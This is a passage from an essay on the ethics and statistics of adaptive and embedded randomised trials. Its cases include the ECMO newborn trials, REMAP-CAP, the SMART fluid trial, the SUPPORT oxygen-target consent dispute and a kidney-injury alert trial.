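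This is close to Berry's view that a patient treated after a trial counts as much as one treated in it. On that view, the right measure is how many people in the whole patient horizon get the worse treatment. The proportion on the worse treatment and the number of failures inside the trial both leave people out. *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* describes Berry as having disproved Korn and Freidlin's conclusion. That claim is too strong, since even in the last column, adapting the odds prevents only three to seven failures among 240 people.

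Thall and Wathen's rule would probably need more than 218 patients with a properly adjusted test. In the simulations of patients changing over time, the rule had a false positive rate of about 9% before any change occurred, and a test that declares a difference too readily also detects real differences more often.

A different weakness of the 2:1 design is that someone has to guess in advance which treatment is better. Korn and Freidlin assumed that the standard treatment could not be the better one. Zhu and colleagues reply that new treatments sometimes turn out worse, even in large late-stage trials. A fixed 2:1 ratio would then give two-thirds of participants the worse treatment, whereas adaptive odds could shift towards the better one.

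When two treatments are almost indistinguishable, the conflict between sparing patients the worse one and preserving statistical power largely disappears. Kundu and colleagues show that their fixed smooth rules then split patients nearly evenly and lose almost no power compared with equal allocation. Because the split is nearly even, the rules also spare hardly any patients the worse treatment.

### More than two treatments

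The case for shifting the odds looks better when there are several treatments. With five treatments and even odds, four-fifths of the patients get something other than the best one. Hey and Kimmelman criticise adaptive odds in two-arm trials but think there may be a compelling ethical basis for using them in trials with more arms. Berry also sees the most promise there.

The simulations support this only for some rules. In *A simulation study of outcome adaptive randomization in multi-arm clinical trials*, Wathen and Thall (2017) found that several common methods were much less likely than equal allocation to select superior treatments in five-arm trials. Korn and Freidlin similarly found that a four-arm trial needed more patients when its randomisation odds adapted to results. Both pairs used variants of Thall and Wathen's rule. Other researchers cited by Robertson and colleagues found that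 a rule aiming for a calculated allocation ratio among three arms increased power by 2 to 4 percentage points. In some cases, the forward-looking Gittins index produced more successes and more power to show that the best treatment beat the standard one.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because power can mean different things in a trial with several arms. It may be the chance of showing that the treatments are not all equal, of picking the best one, or of showing that the best one beats the standard treatment. A rule for allocating patients can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Keeping the standard treatment's share of patients from shrinking often improves the chance of showing that the best treatment beats it, because every new treatment has to be compared with the standard one.

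Extending a two-treatment rule to several treatments can also leave most patients on worse treatments. One natural method compares every pair of treatments and adds up each treatment's scores. Kundu and colleagues prove that even if such a rule becomes less random until every comparison is decisive, the best of $k$ treatments ends up with only $2/k$ of the patients. With five treatments, that is 40%, and the other 60% of patients keep getting something worse indefinitely. Multiplying the pairwise scores instead fixes this, because a treatment that clearly loses to any other gets a score close to zero.

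## What happened when trials adapted to their results

The randomised play-the-winner rule barely favoured the better treatment in simulations. But in the first clinical trial to use it, only one of the twelve patients received the apparently worse treatment. The patients were newborn babies with failing lungs, and the odds of being assigned each treatment shifted quickly because every result favoured the same one. Statisticians still cite the trial as a reason not to shift the odds.

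### The Michigan urn

ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) does the work of a baby's lungs. A pump draws blood from near the heart, passes it through a membrane that adds oxygen, and returns it to the body while the lungs rest. In the early 1980s the alternative was drugs and intensive ventilation, and the ventilation could itself damage the lungs. ECMO requires a drug that stops blood clotting, so doctors worried about bleeding in the brain.

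*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes a trial at the University of Michigan. It enrolled babies over 2 kg who, by the trial's criteria, had at least an 80% chance of dying on the best conventional treatment. In earlier tests without a comparison group, 28 of 40 apparently dying babies of that size had survived on ECMO. The investigators expected about 90% to survive on ECMO and 10% on conventional treatment. They felt obliged to run a randomised trial, but were reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the babies.

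The rule works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, someone draws a ball at random to choose the treatment, then puts it back. An ECMO ball is added whenever a baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment. A conventional ball is added whenever a baby survives on conventional treatment or dies on ECMO. The draws stop once ten balls of one kind have been added.

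| Baby | ECMO balls | Conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | ECMO | Survived |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 91% | ECMO | Survived |

Babies 5 to 9 were also assigned to ECMO by urn draw and survived. After the tenth baby the stopping rule took effect, and two more babies received ECMO and survived. The paper's summary describes all eleven ECMO babies as randomly chosen, but on this account only nine of them were assigned by urn draw.

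The urn was fairly likely to produce a comparison group this small. If ECMO always works and conventional treatment never does, the urn gives conventional treatment to two of the first ten babies on average, and to one or none in 36% of trials. A coin flip would give it to five on average, so the urn saves about three lives per ten babies but often leaves almost no comparison group. Bartlett and colleagues thought afterwards that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. Starting with three of each raises the average number of babies on conventional treatment to about three and lowers the chance of one or none to 13%.

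The investigators nevertheless concluded that the study proved ECMO improves survival. They calculated a probability of 1.0 that ECMO was better, but only by assuming that 90% of these babies would die on conventional treatment. Establishing that death rate is much of the purpose of a comparison group. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reports a test based on the urn's probabilities, which found that a result this favourable to ECMO would occur about 5% of the time if the treatments were equally good. Critics also noted that the baby on conventional treatment was the sickest in the trial.

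The urn could work only because results arrived within days. The trial counted a baby as a success once the lungs had recovered, and all eleven ECMO babies survived to leave hospital. Three of them later died, but too late for their deaths to influence the odds. One, who died at 18 months, had suffered a brain haemorrhage while on ECMO. Of the other two, one was born with a heart defect and the other with a muscle disease.

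The investigators asked parents for consent only after the draw, and only if it had assigned ECMO. They thought that asking beforehand would present distraught parents with options they could not fully understand, and make them feel guilty if they seemed to have chosen wrongly. This reason is humane, but if the investigators expected ECMO to save nine babies in ten, the parents of a baby who was not going to get it had a strong interest in knowing that it existed.

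### Boston's limit on deaths

Ware, a Harvard biostatistician, and medical colleagues at two Boston hospitals reviewed the Michigan results and decided that they did not justify routine use of ECMO. But the hospitals' records suggested that conventional treatment had very poor results. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of the 13 babies they treated for a severe form of persistent pulmonary hypertension, in which too little blood flows through the lungs, died.

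The Boston team therefore limited the number of deaths. They randomised babies in blocks of four, which kept the groups nearly equal, until four babies in either group had died. Every baby after that would get the other treatment, until four had died on that too or enough had survived to show that it was better.

The trial's designers explicitly weighed deaths against statistical power when they set the limit. If 20% of babies survived on conventional treatment and 80% on ECMO, a limit of four deaths gave the trial a 77% chance of detecting the difference. A limit of three would have lowered that chance to 55%, and a limit of five would have raised it only to 84%.

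The trial began in February 1986. Of the first 19 babies, four of the ten given conventional treatment died, and all nine given ECMO survived. Random assignment then ended. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 survived. Their results are weaker evidence than those from the first 19 because they had no comparison group treated at the same time and were older on entry.

Ware also calculated what a neutral observer might have believed after 19 babies. Someone who first thought ECMO equally likely to be worse, the same or better would have ended with probabilities of about 1%, 10% and 89%. Someone who also considered the hospitals' earlier deaths would have been more than 99% sure that ECMO was better. Ware thought randomising any more babies would have been difficult to defend, although some colleagues disagreed.

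An ordinary trial with ten babies in each group would have had about 80% power under the same assumptions. The Boston team rejected that design because eight or more of the ten babies on conventional treatment might have died. Conventional treatment did better than expected, so the trial randomised nearly as many babies as the rejected design would have. The trial's limit on deaths would have saved more lives if conventional treatment had been as bad as the old records suggested.

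Ware preferred switching suddenly to one treatment over changing the odds gradually, because long periods of very unequal odds mean that an occasional baby still gets a treatment that looks inferior. The tenth Michigan baby had a 9% chance of this, while each baby who entered the Boston trial before the switch had a chance of about 50%. Ware's design is easier to justify to an observer, but not necessarily safer for a baby who enters just before the switch.

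The Boston investigators, like those in Michigan, sought consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. Two ethics committees approved this. Ware defended it but acknowledged that withholding information about the study from the other parents raised difficult questions.

### Fixed odds in Britain

American hospitals quickly adopted ECMO for newborns. *Our study 20 years on* (Macrae and Field, 2016) attributes its slower spread elsewhere to the poor quality of the two American trials and to doubts about its cost and long-term effects. British doctors were reluctant to refer babies because they feared that many of the extra survivors would be severely disabled.

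The five British ECMO centres agreed to offer the treatment to newborns only within a randomised trial. Between 1993 and 1995, 55 hospitals enrolled 185 babies. Those assigned to ECMO had to travel to one of the five centres (Roberts, *Economic evaluation and randomised controlled trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*), and 84% received it. The odds of assignment did not change with the results. An independent data monitoring committee reviewed the results and advised the trial's steering committee, which stopped recruitment in November 1995 because ECMO had a clear advantage.

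Across both groups, 81 babies (44%) died before leaving hospital. Elbourne (2002), in a review for the Cochrane Library, reports that nearly half of the children had died or were severely disabled at four years, and that assignment to ECMO reduced this risk by 38%. If the groups were about the same size, roughly 60% of the children assigned to conventional treatment and 37% of those assigned to ECMO had died or were severely disabled. Elbourne also concludes that ECMO does not increase the risk of severe disability among survivors, as British doctors had feared it would.

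In Britain the investigators asked parents for consent before randomising their babies. According to *Making sense of randomization*, an interview study with parents who consented, many understood the trial poorly. Some thought that doctors had chosen the treatment they considered best for the baby, and some whose babies had ECMO believed that they had chosen it themselves. *Zelen randomization* reports the views of 44 parents from a neonatal trial with ordinary consent on the method used in Michigan and Boston. They were evenly divided over whether it was acceptable. Asking beforehand let all the British parents refuse, a choice the American trials had not given every parent, but it did not guarantee that they understood what they were agreeing to.

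### When equipoise ended, and for whom

The Michigan investigators hardly had individual equipoise, since they expected 90% survival on one treatment and 10% on the other. On a strict reading of a doctor's duty of personal care, they should not have randomised even the first baby. There was a stronger case for clinical equipoise, because other informed doctors doubted both ECMO's benefits and the death rates on conventional treatment.

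In a comment published with Ware's article, Berry argued that the Michigan trial and other evidence had shown ECMO to be beneficial before the Boston trial began, and that assigning Boston babies to conventional treatment was unethical. He gave more weight to the historical evidence than to the Boston trial, although he was still checking the records behind Michigan's claim of 80% mortality. *The Parachute Problem* describes a similar objection from Robert Truog, who considered it indefensible to deny newborns a potentially lifesaving treatment for the sake of a control group.

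Ware and his colleague Michael Epstein had argued in 1985 that further randomised trials would be difficult but necessary. They pointed out that Michigan's design always selected one treatment as better, so it would select ECMO half the time if the treatments were equally good. Berry replied that this error rate averages over results that might have occurred but did not, so it is of little use for interpreting a trial in which eleven babies survived on ECMO and the only baby on the other treatment died. He is right that the actual results matter, but drawing a conclusion from them still required knowing how many of those eleven would have survived without ECMO.

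There was also some reason to doubt the historical death rates. In 1985 another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies with persistent pulmonary hypertension had survived on a modified form of ventilation. Then six of Boston's ten conventionally treated babies survived, compared with two of the 13 in the old records. Ware says that this difference is not statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, which he uses for the trial's own results, gives a p-value of about 0.04. He also concedes that his team found those 13 babies by searching the records for groups with high mortality, which would exaggerate the danger of conventional treatment. Berry explained the discrepancy with Michigan by saying that Michigan's babies were generally sicker than Boston's.

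In hindsight, Berry was probably right that ECMO was better, and Ware was right that nobody knew by how much. Clinical equipoise probably still existed when the Boston trial began. The philosopher John Worrall, also discussed in *The Parachute Problem*, argues that further trials would be unethical if the earlier evidence was sufficient. He argues that whether it was sufficient depends partly on whether one accepts the orthodox statistical standard. The ethical disagreement is therefore partly about evidence, and counting the doctors on each side cannot settle that part.

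The British trial is harder to defend on survival alone. By 1993 doctors knew that 28 of Boston's 29 ECMO babies had survived, against six of ten on conventional treatment. But British doctors were also concerned about disability, and six survivors of conventional treatment were far too few for a useful comparison of disability rates. Under London's rule, conventional treatment remained admissible if a reasonable minority of informed experts still recommended it because of that concern. A critic could answer that parents should decide whether to risk disability for their baby's survival. Parents in the trial could enter the draw or accept conventional treatment, but they could not choose ECMO.

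Equipoise also lasted longer for some babies than for others. Elbourne reports that ECMO had short-term benefits for babies with a diaphragmatic hernia (a hole in the muscle below the lungs), but that its overall effect on them remained unclear. So no single date could mark the end of equipoise, even if every expert agreed on the evidence.

### Keeping results from the treating doctors

The British monitoring committee saw results before recruitment ended. Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, had argued that a small group should see such results and the treating doctors should not. They held that a doctor who becomes convinced, for good or bad reasons, that one treatment is better must stop randomising patients. If every doctor could follow the results, many would stop as soon as a trend appeared, before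 the evidence was reliable.

Peto and colleagues considered the last patient in a trial to receive the inferior treatment. The trial would have produced almost equally good evidence if that patient had received the other treatment, so a doctor who has seen the trend cannot justify the assignment. The same reasoning applies to the patient before, and so on, until no trial can produce a clear answer and future patients suffer. Peto and colleagues thought that keeping doctors ignorant of the trend narrowly avoided this paradox, though they admitted that it might seem irrelevant to the moral problem.

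Reacting to every early trend also makes false findings more likely. If investigators check a three-year trial of two equivalent treatments every six months, and publish as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% test, their chance of reporting a false difference is about 15%, not 5%. Peto and colleagues recommended waiting for dozens of deaths before the first look. The Michigan trial adjusted its urn after one baby's result, although its investigators expected a much larger difference than most cancer trials find.

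Berry recalls being surprised to learn that trialists avoided an ethical dilemma by not looking at patients' outcomes. He objects: "Blinding oneself to avoid information that may have ethical implications is itself unethical!"

His charge is strongest when nobody looks at the results during the trial, or when the people who look cannot act on them. Peto and colleagues proposed a committee that would see the results and could stop the trial. But they also expected it to weigh the harm of an inconclusive answer against the harm of continuing to give some patients the treatment that appeared worse. Such a committee may continue the trial when a doctor who knew the same facts would feel bound to stop. Continuing is defensible while informed experts would still disagree after seeing the results, and patients should know that their doctor has agreed not to see those results. If the results would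 persuade every competent doctor, keeping them secret only delays a decision that the committee already has reason to make.

Secrecy also has practical limits. The Boston investigators did not know at first that randomisation had ended, but a heart-lung machine is impossible to hide, and they soon noticed that every new baby was getting one. The trial had no outside committee because the team thought a small study at one institution did not need one. Ware later wrote that an external group might have helped with the difficult decisions.

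### Waiting for more data

According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, the controversy over ECMO was largely why trialists made so little use of shifting odds over the next 20 years. One exception was a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine. It also used randomised play-the-winner, but kept the odds fixed for an initial period to ensure enough patients in the control group.

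Later trials adapted in several ways besides shifting the odds. Berry describes three that he helped design, each of which required a minimum amount of data before certain decisions could be made. CALGB 49907 compared the drug capecitabine with standard chemotherapy in older breast cancer patients. ASTIN tested a stroke drug at many doses, and ThermoCool AF compared a catheter treatment for an irregular heartbeat with drugs.

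| Trial | What could change | Minimum before stopping early | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Odds, after each result | Ten added balls of one kind | The same ten balls |
| Boston | Even odds, then one treatment | Four deaths in one group | The same four deaths |
| CALGB 49907 | Total enrolment, from 600 to 1,800 | 600 patients | At least an 80% predicted chance of a meaningful answer with further follow-up |
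| ASTIN | Doses given, reviewed daily, with at least 20% of patients on placebo | 500 patients with 90-day results | A judgement that no dose was worth pursuing |
| ThermoCool AF | Total enrolment, up to 230 | 150 patients | Over 98% predicted chance of success to stop enrolling, over 99% to claim success at once |

The CALGB 49907 trial stopped enrolling at its first opportunity, with 633 patients. After another 16 months of follow-up, it showed that capecitabine could not replace standard chemotherapy. If the trial had continued to 1,800 patients and half of the additional ones had received capecitabine, more than 580 of them would have had the worse treatment. Stopping early can therefore spare many patients even if the chance of being assigned to each treatment stays the same throughout the trial.

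A minimum number of patients can also keep a trial going for too long. ASTIN compared 15 doses with placebo, and assigned more patients to the highest doses when the lower ones seemed to have no effect. It could not stop for lack of benefit until 500 patients had reached their 90-day assessment, and by then it had randomised 966. Berry counts this in the trial's favour because it was fewer than the planned maximum of 1,300. But he also says that the algorithm's results had long since indicated that it would not find an effective dose, and hundreds of patients joined between that point and the earliest time the trial was allowed to stop.

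ASTIN's fixed minimum share of placebo patients gave it a comparison group throughout, which the Michigan trial had lacked. A trial can therefore set such a minimum without continuing to give patients a drug known to be worse.

### Several treatments and kinds of patient

BATTLE, the lung cancer trial in which patients' odds of receiving each treatment depended on their biomarkers, enrolled 341 patients between 2006 and 2009. Its five biomarker groups averaged only about 68 patients each, and investigators then divided each group among treatments. Because the groups were so small, BATTLE used a hierarchical model, which lets results from one group influence estimates for the others. This helps when the groups respond similarly, but it can pull the estimate for an unusual group towards the average and shift that group's odds towards a less effective treatment.

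I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, went further by letting the set of treatments change. It calculated how likely each treatment was to work for patients with particular biomarkers, and gave those patients higher odds of being assigned the treatments more likely to help them. Treatments that did badly could be dropped, promising ones could "graduate" from the trial, and new ones could join.

Both trials show that investigators can run such designs. They are much weaker evidence that shifting the odds helps patients, because their main purpose was to match treatments to biomarkers, and in I-SPY 2 the rules for dropping and graduating treatments arguably mattered more. A trial that changes several things at once cannot show how its patients would have fared with the same treatments and stopping rules but fixed odds.

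### When the answer comes from another trial

REMAP-CAP began as a trial of treatments for severe pneumonia in which a patient's odds of getting each treatment could change as results came in. Its investigators adapted it for Covid-19 in 2020, and one of its comparisons tested steroids against no steroids. Then RECOVERY, a large British trial, reported that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among Covid patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. REMAP-CAP's investigators halted their steroid comparison because of that result, although their own data had not reached a stopping threshold.

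A rule based only on its own trial's data could easily have continued randomising patients. Suppose that in one trial, 30 of 100 patients on a steroid have died, and 35 of 100 without it. Thompson's rule would still give the next patient about a 23% chance of no steroid. If the rule also counted another trial with 2,000 patients in each group and the same death rates, that chance would fall below one in 1,000. The 23% is correct for the first trial's results alone, but once doctors knew about the second trial, the patient would have little reason to accept a draw based on that figure.

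Even if the software included outside results, someone would still have to judge whether they applied. RECOVERY had tested dexamethasone and REMAP-CAP was testing another steroid, hydrocortisone, so this meant deciding whether the two drugs and the two groups of patients were similar enough. Stopping also left REMAP-CAP's estimate for hydrocortisone less certain than it would have been with more patients. Stopping was still justified if informed doctors would no longer withhold steroids from such patients, because a more precise estimate could not justify denying some of them a treatment that reduced deaths.

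## Randomised tests inside ordinary care

Patients in some randomised trials would hardly notice them. Between June 2015 and April 2017, the SMART trial compared two kinds of intravenous fluid in five intensive care units at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Once a unit had joined the trial, it enrolled every adult it admitted, without asking for consent. Doctors there already used both fluids every day. SMART is much closer than the ECMO trials to the hypothetical hospital's comparison of drugs A and B, and it even worked through the ordering system.

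### Two fluids in intensive care

Critically ill patients often need fluid through a vein. The traditional choice is saline, which contains a lot of chloride. Balanced fluids are closer in composition to blood plasma. Before SMART, several observational studies had linked saline to kidney injury and death, but two small randomised pilot trials had found no difference.

*Balanced crystalloids versus saline in the intensive care unit* (Semler, Self and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in which each unit gave one fluid for a calendar month and the other the next month. Randomisation happened only once, when a computer drew the order for three of the units and gave the other two the opposite order. Doctors could therefore predict the next month's fluid, which would ruin many trials. It probably did little harm here, because the trial included every adult admitted and people who need intensive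 care can rarely wait until the next month.

The pharmacy stocked each unit with that month's fluid. Whenever a doctor ordered fluid, the ordering system displayed a notice about the study and questions about conditions that might make the assigned fluid unwise, such as a brain injury. If the patient had none, the system guided the doctor to the assigned fluid. The senior doctor could still get the other fluid by stating formally that the patient needed it for safety.

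The ethics committee waived consent. Semler and colleagues gave four reasons for thinking that the trial posed minimal risk:

- only patients whose doctor had already decided to give fluid would receive any
- the units already used all the fluids in the study
- no conclusive evidence favoured one of them
- the system checked at every order that the doctor did not think the patient needed a particular fluid.

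Getting consent from each patient before the first infusion would also have been impracticable. About a third were on a ventilator when they entered the trial.

*Balanced Crystalloids versus Saline in Critically Ill Adults* (Semler, Self and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 15,802 patients. The main outcome, which was death, new dialysis or lasting kidney damage within 30 days, occurred in 14.3% of patients on balanced fluids and 15.4% of those on saline, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Within 30 days, 10.3% and 11.1% respectively had died in hospital, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference in the main outcome is real, about 84 of the 7,860 patients on saline would have avoided one of these outcomes on balanced fluids.

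A monitoring board of two specialists from other institutions reviewed the results twice during the trial. Its rule for stopping early required a difference of at least 2.6 percentage points in the main outcome and very strong statistical evidence. The final difference was 1.1 points, so the board could hardly have stopped the trial early to spare patients from saline. Reliably detecting a difference that small requires thousands of patients.

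A companion trial in Vanderbilt's emergency department enrolled 13,347 less severely ill adults, also without consent. According to *Saline versus balanced crystalloids for intravenous fluid therapy in the emergency department*, the committee granted the waiver because doctors routinely prescribed both fluids. *Balanced Crystalloids versus Saline in Noncritically Ill Adults* reports no difference in the main outcome, days spent out of hospital, but fewer kidney events with balanced fluids (4.7% against 5.6%).

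The waiver of consent was reasonable in intensive care, but the trial's design allowed for more choice than patients were given. Only the doctor had a formal way to get the other fluid. The pharmacy stocked it, so the units could have used a bedside notice to offer the same option to relatives and to patients who were awake. Few people would probably have used it, since hardly anyone has a preference about how much chloride a fluid contains.

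### Oxygen for premature babies

SUPPORT also compared two options within accepted practice. Its investigators asked for consent, but they faced far more criticism than one would expect given that the SMART team received a waiver of consent.

Very premature babies often need extra oxygen. Too much can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, and too little can kill. In the 1960s doctors restricted oxygen to protect babies' sight, which by a later estimate caused 16 extra deaths for each case of blindness prevented. By the time of the SUPPORT trial, doctors could monitor blood oxygen continuously and aim for a target range. In a study of five neonatal units, 27% of babies developed severe eye disease where the target was 88 to 98%, compared with 6% where it was 70 to 90%. Death rates did not differ significantly, and lower targets were becoming common.

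In the trial reported in *Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Carlo, Finer and colleagues, 2010), investigators assigned 1,316 babies, born between 24 and 27 completed weeks of pregnancy, to an oxygen saturation target of 85–89% or 91–95%. They altered the oxygen monitors so that staff would not know which target a baby had. Staff aimed for a reading of 88–92% for every baby, but a reading of 90% meant a true saturation of 87% in the lower group and 93% in the higher group.

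Parents gave written consent before the birth for 1,384 babies, 68 of whom were never randomised. They refused for 748, about 35% of the babies whose parents were asked, which is evidence against a committee's assumption that nobody would mind.

| | Lower target | Higher target |
|---|---|---|
| Died before leaving hospital | 130 of 654 (19.9%) | 107 of 662 (16.2%) |
| Severe eye disease among survivors | 41 of 475 (8.6%) | 91 of 509 (17.9%) |
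| Either, where known | 171 of 605 (28.3%) | 198 of 616 (32.1%) |

The last row gives the trial's main outcome, which did not differ significantly between the groups because the lower target reduced eye disease but increased deaths. Carlo and colleagues estimated about one additional death for every two cases of severe eye disease prevented.

### The dispute over the consent forms

According to the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) received an emailed complaint about the trial in May 2011. OHRP oversees the protection of people in research that the department funds or conducts. In March 2013, OHRP found that the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a lead site, had broken the rules on informed consent by failing "to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death".

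BioWorld's *Informed consent failure spurs call to suspend baby trials* quotes the consent form sentence that caused much of the controversy: "There is no predictable increase in risk for your baby." The form justified this on the grounds that both ranges were within the standard of care, but it also listed a lower chance of severe eye disease as a possible benefit.

In a second letter that June, OHRP (2013) acknowledged that the Alabama form mentioned the link between lower targets and less eye disease. But the form's section on risks omitted that link, and the form never mentioned any risk from lower oxygen. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, then examined the trial's protocol and the forms from 22 institutions, and concluded that the Alabama form's deficiencies were far more serious than OHRP had indicated.

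Others defended the investigators. A group of bioethicists urged OHRP in June 2013 to withdraw its finding, according to Relias Media's *Controversy stimulates informed consent debate*. *Comparative effectiveness research*, a paper about what to do when experts disagree about risks, sets out part of the scientific defence. When the trial began, the evidence showed no difference in survival within the range tested, and it was not clear that the lower end would reduce eye disease. On this view, the investigators could not have warned parents of a danger nobody had good reason to expect.

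This defence is weak for eye disease. The investigators designed the trial to test whether a lower target would reduce it, and they had data suggesting a large effect. If a lower target reduces the risk of eye disease, the group with the higher target faces a greater risk, and parents who read about the benefit needed to read about that risk too.

The argument about deaths is more evenly balanced. Trials in the 1950s had found about five extra deaths per 100 babies when doctors restricted oxygen, but those doctors restricted it more crudely and without continuous monitoring. SUPPORT counted death in its main outcome, which critics could cite, but investigators have to count deaths whether or not they expect a difference, because a baby who dies early cannot develop eye disease. Still, the investigators considered the safety of low targets an open concern, which was one reason the monitoring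 committee tracked deaths. They could have accurately told parents in one sentence of the consent form that doctors did not know whether more babies would die with one target than with the other.

### Whether "both are standard care" means no added risk

Whether joining the trial meant "no predictable increase in risk" compared with staying out of it depends, as with drugs A and B, on how often doctors would have used each option anyway. The figures below apply SUPPORT's death rates to 1,316 babies under three hypothetical patterns of ordinary care.

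| Ordinary care would have used | Expected deaths in ordinary care | Deaths in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Higher target for 80% of babies | about 222 | 237 |
| Each target for half | about 237 | 237 |
| Lower target for 80% of babies | about 252 | 237 |

Both targets are standard care in every row, but the trial is associated with about 15 more deaths in the first row and 15 fewer in the last. Two treatments can both be called standard if doctors use both of them, however often and for whichever patients. Ordinary care might also have kept many babies near the middle of the range, which the trial did not target for either group.

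Nobody knew the death rates in advance. That uncertainty gives a committee good grounds to approve such a trial, but it is a poor reason to leave death off the consent form. Relias Media quotes Marilyn Fisher, a paediatrician in Albany, explaining OHRP's reasoning that babies in either group might have had a higher or lower risk of blindness, brain injury or death than if they had not taken part. Even in the middle row, where the total stays the same, joining the trial changes which babies get which target.

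This matters more for oxygen than for intravenous fluids because the choice of oxygen target may involve a trade-off between survival and sight. Some parents would accept a considerable risk to their baby's sight for a slightly better chance of survival. If they had known about this possible trade-off, they could have refused the trial and discussed the target with their doctor. A patient choosing between saline and a balanced fluid has no comparable reason to prefer one, unless the evidence shows that it works better.

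SUPPORT also shows that SMART's reasons for waiving consent are weak evidence of how dangerous a trial is. The babies were going to receive oxygen anyway, neonatal units used both targets, and no conclusive data favoured either. Those are three of the four reasons that Semler and colleagues gave, yet death rates in the two groups differed by nearly four percentage points. The remaining reason, a check with the doctor at each order, does protect patients, but only those whose doctor has grounds for an exception.

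None of this means the trial should not have taken place. SUPPORT and four similar trials in other countries together randomised 4,965 babies, according to *Supplemental Oxygen in the Newborn*. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* reports that the pooled results confirmed higher mortality with the lower target and showed more eye disease with the higher target, but no difference in severe visual impairment. International bodies now recommend a target of 90–95%. Without the trials, the drift towards lower targets would probably have continued, and each hospital would have seen too few deaths to notice the effect.

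### A kidney alert and some unexplained deaths

People expect drugs, fluids and oxygen to carry some risk because they act on the body. A message on a doctor's screen seems less risky. F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist at Yale, thought so when he designed a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often miss.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports on 6,030 adults at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The records software detected each case from blood tests and assigned the patient at random. For half the patients, a pop-up alerted anyone able to order treatment to the kidney injury and linked to a list of suggested tests. For the other half, the software logged the alert without showing it. Their doctors could still see the blood results and make the diagnosis themselves.

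Two ethics committees reviewed the trial as research and waived consent, for reasons Wilson explains in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021). Informing doctors of a diagnosis did not seem to infringe anyone's rights or welfare, and a message that only assembled existing information seemed to pose minimal risk. Asking for consent would also have defeated the trial's purpose, because the researchers would have had to tell patients in the comparison group about their kidney injury and then ask them not to mention it to their doctors. The team left intravenous fluids out of the suggested orders to keep the risk low.

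Overall the alert made no difference. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died within 14 days, in 21.3% of those with the alert and 20.9% of those without. The deaths, however, followed a strange pattern. (The figures for the teaching hospitals are the totals minus the other two hospitals.)

| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
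| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

If the alert caused the difference at the non-teaching hospitals, it led to about 27 deaths there. Wilson's team checked that they had not swapped the two groups by mistake, then reviewed every death at those hospitals and found no common cause. Extra fluids, drug exposure and the burden of other alerts did not explain the deaths either. The team speculated that the alert might have distracted staff from more important work or pushed them to act when they should have waited, but had no evidence for either explanation.

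Chance is a serious possible explanation for the excess deaths. The investigators had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals and four outcomes (the combined one and its three parts) give 24 comparisons. If these were independent, at least one result as extreme as the one for deaths (p = 0.003) would appear in about 7% of trials of an alert that had no effect. Patients at the teaching hospitals also did slightly better with the alert, which would need explaining if the alert caused the excess deaths.

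But in the two years before the trial, 8.6% of such patients at the non-teaching hospitals had died, the same as in the group without alerts, so that group was not unusually lucky. The difference between the groups shrank but did not disappear after adjusting for how ill patients were. Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating, which fits the evidence better than their statement that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". The trial did show that nobody could be sure the risk was minimal without testing. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, later pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that alerts were not associated with lower mortality.

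The monitoring could not have caught the problem early. The formal interim analysis came when half the patients had enrolled, before the two non-teaching hospitals had joined, and the board never analysed the hospitals separately. Separate analyses might not have helped either. The guideline was to stop for harm at a p-value of 0.005 or less, and at the end of the trial the p-value for the main outcome at the non-teaching hospitals was 0.006. A board that wants to protect patients at small hospitals needs a stopping rule written for those hospitals, and will have to accept some false alarms.

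A hospital could switch the alert on for every patient with no real oversight, but a researcher who wanted to switch it on for half of them might now struggle to get a waiver. If the two non-teaching hospitals had simply installed the alert, all 765 patients would have had it, any harm would have been about twice as large, and there would have been no comparison group in which to see it. Wilson and his ethics committee therefore worked out a way for such trials to continue with closer monitoring. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues then tested alerts about specific drugs in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023).

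### Hospital A/B tests and the quality-improvement label

Websites routinely show two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and keep whichever does better, a method known as A/B testing. In 2019 NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, described a programme of rapid randomised tests of its own reminders and alerts, which it ran as quality improvement. The programme shows that a hospital can randomise and still call the work quality improvement, a label for which the hypothetical hospital was tempted to give up its random draw. It does not settle whether the law permits this in a given case.

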